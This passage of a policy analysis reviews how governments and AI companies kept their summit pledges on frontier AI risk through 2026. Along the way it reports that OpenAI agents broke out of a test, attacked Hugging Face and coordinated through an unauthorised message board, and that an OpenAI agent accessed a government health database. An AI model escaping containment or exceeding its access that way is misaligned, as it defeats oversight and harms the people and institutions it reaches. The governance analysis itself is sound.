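Anthropic also made the clearest retreat. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing collective action problems. Zhang and colleagues quote METR's policy director, who saw the change as "more evidence that society is not prepared" for catastrophic risks. The company's reason fits the tariff model of Downs and colleagues, in which no one can sustain deep restraint while competitors remain free to cheat. Critics had noticed similar escape clauses a year earlier in some new frameworks, which let a company loosen its safeguards if rivals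 did without them.

By this count, the number of companies with all three elements falls to five. Anthropic has kept revising its policy, and METR's *Published company policies* lists version 3.4, but METR has not published a newer count.

California's law now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, which covers part of what the companies promised in Seoul. But the law leaves most of the framework's content to the developers, so a company can drop a promise by publishing a revised framework and following that one.

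#### Later pledges

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed a domestic pledge to assess their models before release and test them throughout their use. Five more signed an updated version at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. The updated pledge includes better assessment of how people might misuse AI in "frontier fields".

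Chinese companies seem to have done more safety testing than they have published. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based consultancy, in which only three of 13 Chinese developers had published risk evaluation results. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack skills without releasing the findings. A company that tests in private may be safer than one that does not test, but outsiders cannot confirm that it is.

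At New Delhi, developers promised usage data and tests in more languages, which have little to do with severe risk. The Paris Call returned to severe risk. Of the nine companies that Government.nl lists as signatories, five had already signed in Seoul: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. All of these except Mistral had published a framework by December 2025. In Paris, all five accepted a new duty to be able to shut models down, but they did not repeat their Seoul promise to stop developing a model whose risks they could not control.

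### What would have happened anyway

Much of this follow-through began before the declaration that seems to have caused it. The taskforce that became the British institute dates from April 2023, seven months before Bletchley, according to Araujo and colleagues. Ritchie and colleagues report that in 2018 a House of Lords committee had already proposed a British summit on the ethical use of AI, which it hoped to hold by the end of 2019.

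Other signatories had also begun work before signing the relevant declaration. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. China's registration rules took effect in August 2023. Singapore turned an existing research centre, funded in 2022, into its safety institute. Canada announced the money for its institute in April 2024, after Bletchley but a month before Seoul. UN members had already agreed to create the scientific panel and dialogue when the Paris signatories promised to start them.

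Bletchley probably had more influence on how governments designed the institutes than on their decisions to act on AI. Araujo and colleagues think the process leading up to the summit heavily influenced the British, American and Japanese institutes. Without it, these governments might have given the work to standards agencies, regulators or the security services, each with its own methods. Because the institutes were similar, they could start comparing tests within a year.

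The company frameworks are better evidence that a summit changed behaviour. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered only three frameworks. Another nine companies had published theirs by December 2025, several just as the promise to publish fell due. The deadline explains that timing better than a general rise in concern does.

All 12 companies on METR's list had signed in Seoul, although several non-signatories also build capable models. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit, had not signed, though it published a detailed framework with Concordia AI in July 2025. Companies willing to publish a framework were also more likely to sign, so the difference between signatories and the rest overstates the effect of the pledge. But this is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because eight companies signed and then did not publish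 a full framework.

Signing makes less visible difference among governments. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris 2025 statement, which made narrowing digital divides a priority. Four months later, all G7 members promised to work with developing countries on the same problem. Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen gave the United States and Britain full marks for keeping that promise. Of the six members that had signed in Paris, five got full marks and Germany got half. This is weak evidence, since it covers only eight governments and the scoring method was generous, but it doesn't suggest that signing the Paris statement made governments work harder on digital divides.

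Concerns about a product already in use can also lead governments to act without a summit declaration. In early 2026 OpenClaw, an AI agent that can act on its user's computer, spread quickly through Chinese companies and local governments. Officials warned that it might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important data, and they restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies.

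It is harder to tell whether the laws in California and New York support the stepping-stone prediction. Zhang and colleagues write that the company frameworks informed binding rules in both states and in the EU. The sequence appears to fit, since a voluntary practice became an international pledge in 2024 and a law in 2025. But California had started legislating on its own. A legislator introduced a bill requiring safety protocols for the largest models in February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit. The governor vetoed it that September, and Senate Bill 53 was its narrower successor. The Seoul pledge may have made the second bill easier to accept, since many of the companies had already agreed to write such frameworks.

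### Precise promises and broad ones

Precise promises have not been kept more reliably than broad ones. Four promises in the table had deadlines. Governments met again and received an interim science report on time, but ministers missed their deadline for severe-risk thresholds, and only 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework ten months after their deadline. The promises without deadlines include three clear successes and several whose results nobody can judge.

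The G7's record on other subjects is just as mixed. One of the most specific promises from the Kananaskis summit, to develop a roadmap for the trade in critical minerals, received the lowest score, 31 percent. Looser promises, such as supporting biodiversity and promoting investment in quantum technology, received full marks. But a year earlier, every member received full marks for a very precise promise to provide Ukraine with about $50 billion in loans by the end of the year.

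How much a commitment demands of its signatories, and whether they can fulfil it on their own, seem to matter more than how precisely it is worded. The Ukraine loans were expensive, but the members had already agreed that profits on frozen Russian assets would cover the repayments. A company can write a safety framework by itself in a few months. Governments had to agree with one another on severe-risk thresholds, and would then face pressure to act on those thresholds. A company that kept a promise to halt development could lose its lead.

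Outsiders can see when a precise commitment has not been met. METR could name the companies without a framework because they had agreed to publish a specific document by a set date, and legislators could later require the same document by law. Nobody could make a similar list for the New Delhi Declaration, although nearly five times as many parties endorsed it.

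## Whether broad texts drew attention away from frontier risk

Critics of the Paris 2025 statement and the New Delhi Declaration feared that these broad texts would lead governments to spend less time on frontier risk. No compliance score would detect this, because a government could keep every promise it made at a summit and still give frontier risk less time than it otherwise would have. In 2023, other critics had made the opposite complaint, that talk of catastrophe was taking time away from harms people already suffered. Both complaints assume that when governments pay more attention to one AI problem, they pay less to another.

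### The dilution argument

The dilution argument is that ministers, diplomats and their advisers have limited time for AI, that they spent it on other subjects at the Paris and New Delhi summits, and that they therefore did less about frontier risk than they would have if the summits had kept to that subject.

Critics made versions of this argument after both the Paris and New Delhi summits. In a commentary on Paris subtitled "Au Revoir, global AI Safety?", Torchio examined whether governments had retreated from the agenda of Bletchley and Seoul, and worried that the coalition behind it might be breaking up. After New Delhi, CeSIA, a French think tank that works on preventing major risks from AI, published *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("Seven Chakras and Zero Constraint for AI"). It thought the declaration's principles "read more like spiritual aspirations than real-world obligations".

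CeSIA contrasted the declaration with what the heads of three leading developers had said within days of one another. These executives publicly asked for more oversight than governments did in their joint text that February. Sam Altman of OpenAI thought the world might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted at least minimum shared standards. Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought a global treaty that China would sign was possible.

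However, CeSIA attributed the weak text partly to American opposition to global governance of AI, and did not blame India's choice of subjects. If that is right, a New Delhi summit devoted entirely to frontier risk might have ended with an equally weak declaration.

The premise that time is limited is most convincing for a single meeting. A minister who spends an hour of a two-day summit on energy can't spend that hour on dangerous models. Over a year, a government can make time for both by hiring people, sending different officials to different meetings, or calling another meeting.

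The agendas and final texts are good evidence that both summits dealt mostly with subjects other than frontier risk. It is much harder to show that governments did less about frontier risk as a result.

The clearest candidate for such a loss is the Seoul ministers' unfinished plan for severe-risk thresholds. If a summit had put frontier risk on its agenda, someone would at least have had to explain the delay, though the plan required agreement from so many governments that it might have failed anyway.

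Work on frontier risk that did not need a summit mostly continued, including the safety institutes' joint tests and Yoshua Bengio's science report. This roughly fits the displacement prediction, since frontier risk lost attention mainly at the summits, which had broadened their subject. Governments lost the chance to make decisions there that only ministers from many countries could make together.

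### The opposite charge

One can also make the dilution argument in reverse, by arguing that officials have limited time for AI and spend it on speculative catastrophes, so they do less about present harms and the needs of poorer countries.

The best-known argument for focusing on AI's present risks instead of existential risk is a 2023 editorial in *Nature* headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes the editorial and, as its title suggests, argues that a large enough possible harm deserves attention even when it is unlikely. It also records that existential risk was discussed in the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament before the Bletchley summit, so the editorial was right that the subject was prominent that year.

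A British House of Lords committee made a milder version of the charge. It judged fears of human extinction exaggerated, though it did not rule out catastrophe, and it did not want those fears to distract policymakers from cyberattacks, child sexual exploitation material, terrorist content and disinformation.

*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* describes existential risk as a concern of wealthy parties in the global North, who end up "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". Its example of actual suffering is misinformation in Kenya, which was doing damage before large language models existed. The paper accepts that existential risk deserves some attention but objects to ranking it first. This directly challenges the Bletchley signatories, who called frontier risk "especially urgent".

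In September 2026 Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral, made a related accusation. He said leading AI companies were using the safety debate to cover for their own carelessness, according to Slashdot's *Mistral CEO Says US AI Safety Debate Masks Competitors' 'Negligence'* (2026), which relays a CNBC interview. On this view, talk of future danger hides developers' poor conduct today. Mistral signed the Paris Call six weeks later, so Mensch evidently did not think every text about frontier risk served that purpose.

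*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the charge that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms into steps and questions each. One step is that such talk increases hype and investment in AI, which then draws attention away from present harms. A simpler explanation for the rise in both talk and investment is that ChatGPT attracted investors and alarmed people about where the technology was heading. Even if the talk did increase investment, more investment would not necessarily mean less concern about bias or fraud.

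The same objection applies to the dilution argument. A summit's broad agenda and a slowdown in joint work on frontier risk could both have another cause, such as a new American administration or a host country's wish to attract investors. In that case, narrowing the agenda would not have restored the work.

The UN record also gives little support to the opposite charge, that talk of catastrophe drew diplomats' attention away from inclusion. Within eight months of the Bletchley summit, the General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI that were mainly about unequal access. The effect on research funding and news coverage may have been different, since neither depends on what the Assembly adopts.

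### Five headlines and 10,800 people

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the opposite concern, that talk of existential risk distracts the public from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants, recruited through the survey platform Prolific and balanced for political ideology and gender. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans; the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one.

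Each participant in a treatment group read five headlines with short opening texts. One group read only about existential threats, another only about immediate harms such as bias, and another only about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone between newspapers would not affect the results. Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

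The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed people's ratings compared with the control group. A fall in any of the last three rows would support the charge of distraction.

| Rating | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | Not tested | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | Not tested | +0.12, not significant after adjustment |
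| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | Not tested | −0.42, borderline after adjustment | +0.11, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | Not tested | +0.36, not significant after adjustment | +0.07, not significant |

The adjustment matters because the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5 percent threshold, 69 tests would produce three or four false positives on average even if the headlines had no effect.

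People who read about existential threats became more worried about them and, on the whole, no less worried about immediate harms. In the first experiment, they became slightly more worried about both. The exception was in May, when worry about immediate harms fell by 0.42 points. That fall came very close to statistical significance, but it did not reappear in June with a larger American sample. Participants also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

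These experiments are good evidence against a simple version of the opposite charge, that frightening headlines make people forget about discrimination and lost jobs. They are weaker evidence about dilution. Testing for dilution would mean checking whether reading about AI's benefits or immediate harms makes people less worried about existential threats. Some participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments read such headlines, but the published tests of distraction cover only the group that read about existential risk. The data are in a public archive, so someone else could run the comparison.

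### From public opinion to diplomatic agendas

Ratings are a lenient test of whether attention to one danger takes attention away from others, because a survey respondent can give every danger a nine out of ten. A summit host, by contrast, has to decide what goes first on the agenda, and a foreign ministry with three officials working on AI cannot send them to six meetings at once. Rankings would be a stricter test, because moving one problem up moves another down. The researchers collected rankings in the first two experiments, but their main results rest on ratings.

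The experiments also measured what people thought just after reading five headlines, whereas diplomats spend months working on a declaration about subjects the host chose. Public concern may still reach the agenda eventually, through newspapers and elections, but the host's interests and the guests' objections also influence the agenda.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It accepts the survey results as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented social, economic and environmental harms. The survey experiments do not refute this claim because it concerns institutions.

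The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements at the General Assembly's high-level debate in September 2026. Four years earlier, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, only five delegations had raised it. The total attention that governments give to AI is therefore not fixed, at least over a few years.

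When the number of speeches grows this much, a subject can take up a smaller share of them and still get more attention. Suppose, with invented figures, that two of the five delegations mentioned frontier risk in 2022 and 26 of the 128 did so in 2026. Its share would have halved, from 40 to 20 percent, while the number of speeches about it rose thirteenfold. Critics who say broad texts dilute attention could accurately cite the percentages, and defenders of those texts could accurately cite the totals. The totals matter more if the aim is to have enough informed governments to negotiate an agreement, while the percentages matter more inside a summit, where time is fixed.

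The UN count includes any mention of AI, however brief, and does not separate frontier risk from other subjects. According to the UN's summary, questions of control, accountability and equitable access were all prominent, so neither frontier risk nor the broader concerns seem to have displaced the other. Days before the session opened, Secretary-General António Guterres had similarly named runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequality as three existential threats.

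### The Security Council takes up frontier risk

On 23 September 2026, two days after the Nordic leaders published the Call for Control, the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI. France held the Council's presidency that month, and the French foreign minister chaired the meeting. Because the Council deals with international peace and security, France had to explain why AI models belonged on its agenda. According to the Center on International Cooperation, France argued that AI gives more people access to expertise that can be used to cause harm in the cyber, biological and chemical domains.

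Bengio spoke as co-chair of the UN's scientific panel. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he named catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control as the main threats, and asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also wanted governments to license frontier AI, which went further than any of the summit declarations.

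The other speakers from outside government were Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked in July. Altman said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that people can keep them aligned, monitored and safe. Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and ways for states to check each other's claims.

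Amodei's first proposal separates the number of signatories from the number of subjects, which the dilution argument tends to combine. If nearly every government agreed not to use AI for biological weapons, the agreement would have as wide a membership as New Delhi's and a narrower subject than Bletchley's. The risk of dilution comes more from adding subjects than from adding states, although hosts often add subjects to attract more states.

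Governments used the meeting to repeat positions they already held. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, Michael Kratsios, for the United States, argued that rapid progress was no reason to pause. The Center on International Cooperation reports that he also warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for equal weight on development and security. Russia's delegate wanted humans to control AI but thought each state should decide how. The British foreign secretary said people would get AI's full benefits only once regulation was in place, a stronger position than British ministers have taken on their own delayed law.

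The United States, China and Russia therefore all spent time on frontier risk that week without signing the Call for Control. This attention does not appear in counts of signatories, but it did not bring the American and Chinese positions on global governance any closer.

### Who had signed the broad texts

If signing a broad text uses up a government's interest in AI or satisfies its critics, signatories of the Paris 2025 statement should have been slow to support the frontier texts of 2026. The table compares the lists, using the names that the President of Finland published on 21 September and those on Government.nl for 10 November.

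| Frontier text | Countries | Had signed the Paris 2025 statement | Had not signed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control, at launch | 20 | 16 | Bahrain, Iceland, Moldova, Türkiye |
| Paris Call, second day | 9 | 6 | Bahrain, Sierra Leone, United Kingdom |

At least six of the nine Paris Call countries, including the United Kingdom, had also endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. So at least seven of the nine had signed one of the two broad texts, and five of those (Canada, Finland, France, Japan and Norway) had signed both.

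The record of who signed is fairly strong evidence that broad texts did not draw attention away from frontier risk for long. Most of the governments behind the two frontier texts had supported declarations that barely mentioned frontier risk, and they still returned to the subject. Britain and the United States, the best-known refusers of the Paris 2025 statement, did not return to it sooner. Britain signed one of the frontier texts and the United States signed neither.

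The overlap doesn't show that the broad texts helped, since active governments tend to sign most texts. It is also consistent with a weaker form of displacement, in which broad summits postponed joint work on frontier risk without ending it. The Call for Control came 28 months after the Seoul ministers' statement, and in that time the summit series produced no declaration centred on frontier risk. AI systems improved greatly over that period, so a two-year delay could do harm even if every government eventually returned to the subject.

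### What brought frontier risk back

The rival explanation is that events determined the timing. More capable models, incidents in which AI systems exceeded their limits, and warnings from researchers and executives could each have pushed leaders to act regardless of what they had already signed, but only if they came before the text they are meant to explain.

| Date | Event or text | Type |
|---|---|---|
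| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris 2025 statement | Broad text |
| May 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 with extra protections, unable to rule out a dangerous capability | More capable model |
| 18–19 February 2026 | New Delhi summit | Broad text |
| February 2026 | Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic support global oversight | Warning |
| February 2026 | France's G7 presidency says it wants a global consensus on AI safety | Change of policy |
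| July 2026 | OpenAI's agents break out of a test and attack Hugging Face | Incident |
| September 2026 | Guterres calls runaway AI an existential threat; the UN's scientific panel describes the July attack | Warnings |
| 21 September 2026 | Call for Control | Frontier text |
| 23 September 2026 | Australia discloses that an OpenAI agent accessed a government health database | Incident |
| 23 September 2026 | Security Council meeting | Debate |
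| 9 November 2026 | Paris Call | Frontier text |

Better models alone do not explain the timing well. Models improved throughout 2025, and by May a leading developer was already taking special precautions with one of them. Nine months later, governments in New Delhi still wrote nothing about dangerous capabilities. However, earlier models could not have carried out the July attack.

Warnings are also unlikely to be the sole cause. Leading scientists and chief executives signed a public statement in May 2023 on the risk of extinction from AI, and three of the most important executives asked for global oversight around the time of the New Delhi summit. Governments therefore had plenty of warnings when they wrote their least specific text. Warnings may have become more persuasive once there was an incident to cite. The leaders behind the Call for Control cited the recent incidents first, then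 the scientists and executives who feared that development could outpace the ability to manage its risks.

The incidents are the best-fitting explanation for the attention to frontier risk. The July attack came about two months before the Call, and the leaders' description closely matches it. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board. Countries with very different records on declarations responded within weeks. In the same week of September, the United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents, although neither signed the Call. Signatories and non-signatories reacted at about the same time, as we would expect if events drive attention.

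Not every incident became public early enough to influence every declaration. Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, disclosed the health database breach two days after he signed the Call. He may have known about it earlier, so it could have influenced him, but it can't have influenced leaders who learned of it from his announcement. It could have influenced the signatories of the Paris Call in November.

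France also began to change direction before the July attack. In February, in the week after the New Delhi summit, CeSIA reported that the French presidency of the G7 wanted to "work toward global consensus on AI safety". Only days earlier, France had endorsed a text that left the subject out. The attack may have pushed France further in the same direction.

A broad process also helped bring attention back to frontier risk in a small but traceable way. In September 2026 the UN's scientific panel, which the Paris 2025 signatories had promised to help start, published an account of the July attack, and one of its co-chairs briefed the Security Council. The Paris statement contributed little to this, since the panel was already planned. But the panel, which governments had set up with experts from every region and without any focus on catastrophe, gave them an authoritative description of a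 loss of control when they needed one.

### Whether the Paris Call has teeth

The renewed attention to frontier risk did not satisfy CeSIA. Stanciuc reported that the think tank thought the Paris Call lacked enforcement power. CeSIA had already said in February what it would prefer.

CeSIA wanted an agency for AI comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sets safety standards for nuclear power and sends inspectors. Governments would agree on red lines that no developer could cross, and the agency would verify that nobody had. The Paris Call contains some of the groundwork, since its signatories promised common evaluation methods and put verification among their urgent aims. But the criticism of the Call is accurate, because the signatories drew no red lines, gave nobody the power to inspect, and set no penalty for breaking their promises.

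One reply is that a text with few signatories can set a standard that others sign up to later. The Call for Control and the Paris Call both gained countries within days. CeSIA itself had argued in February that other countries could move ahead despite an American veto, and the two autumn texts showed that they could.

Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reported on the day of the Paris meeting that the British government hoped to bring international AI standards to the G20 in 2027. At least eight of the G20's 19 member countries had signed one of the two frontier texts by 10 November: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Kingdom. Switzerland, which will host the next AI summit, also in 2027, has said it wants to return to governance.

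This reply is stronger for incident reporting, where everyone gains from a common format, than for shutdowns and outside tests, where a developer can profit from others' restraint. More signatures would help with shutdowns and tests only if they came from the countries where the main competitors are based, chiefly the United States and China.

The United States and China are both members of the G20, which works by consensus. Britain may therefore have to choose in 2027 between a text weak enough for both to accept and a stronger one that it publishes outside the G20 with fewer partners.
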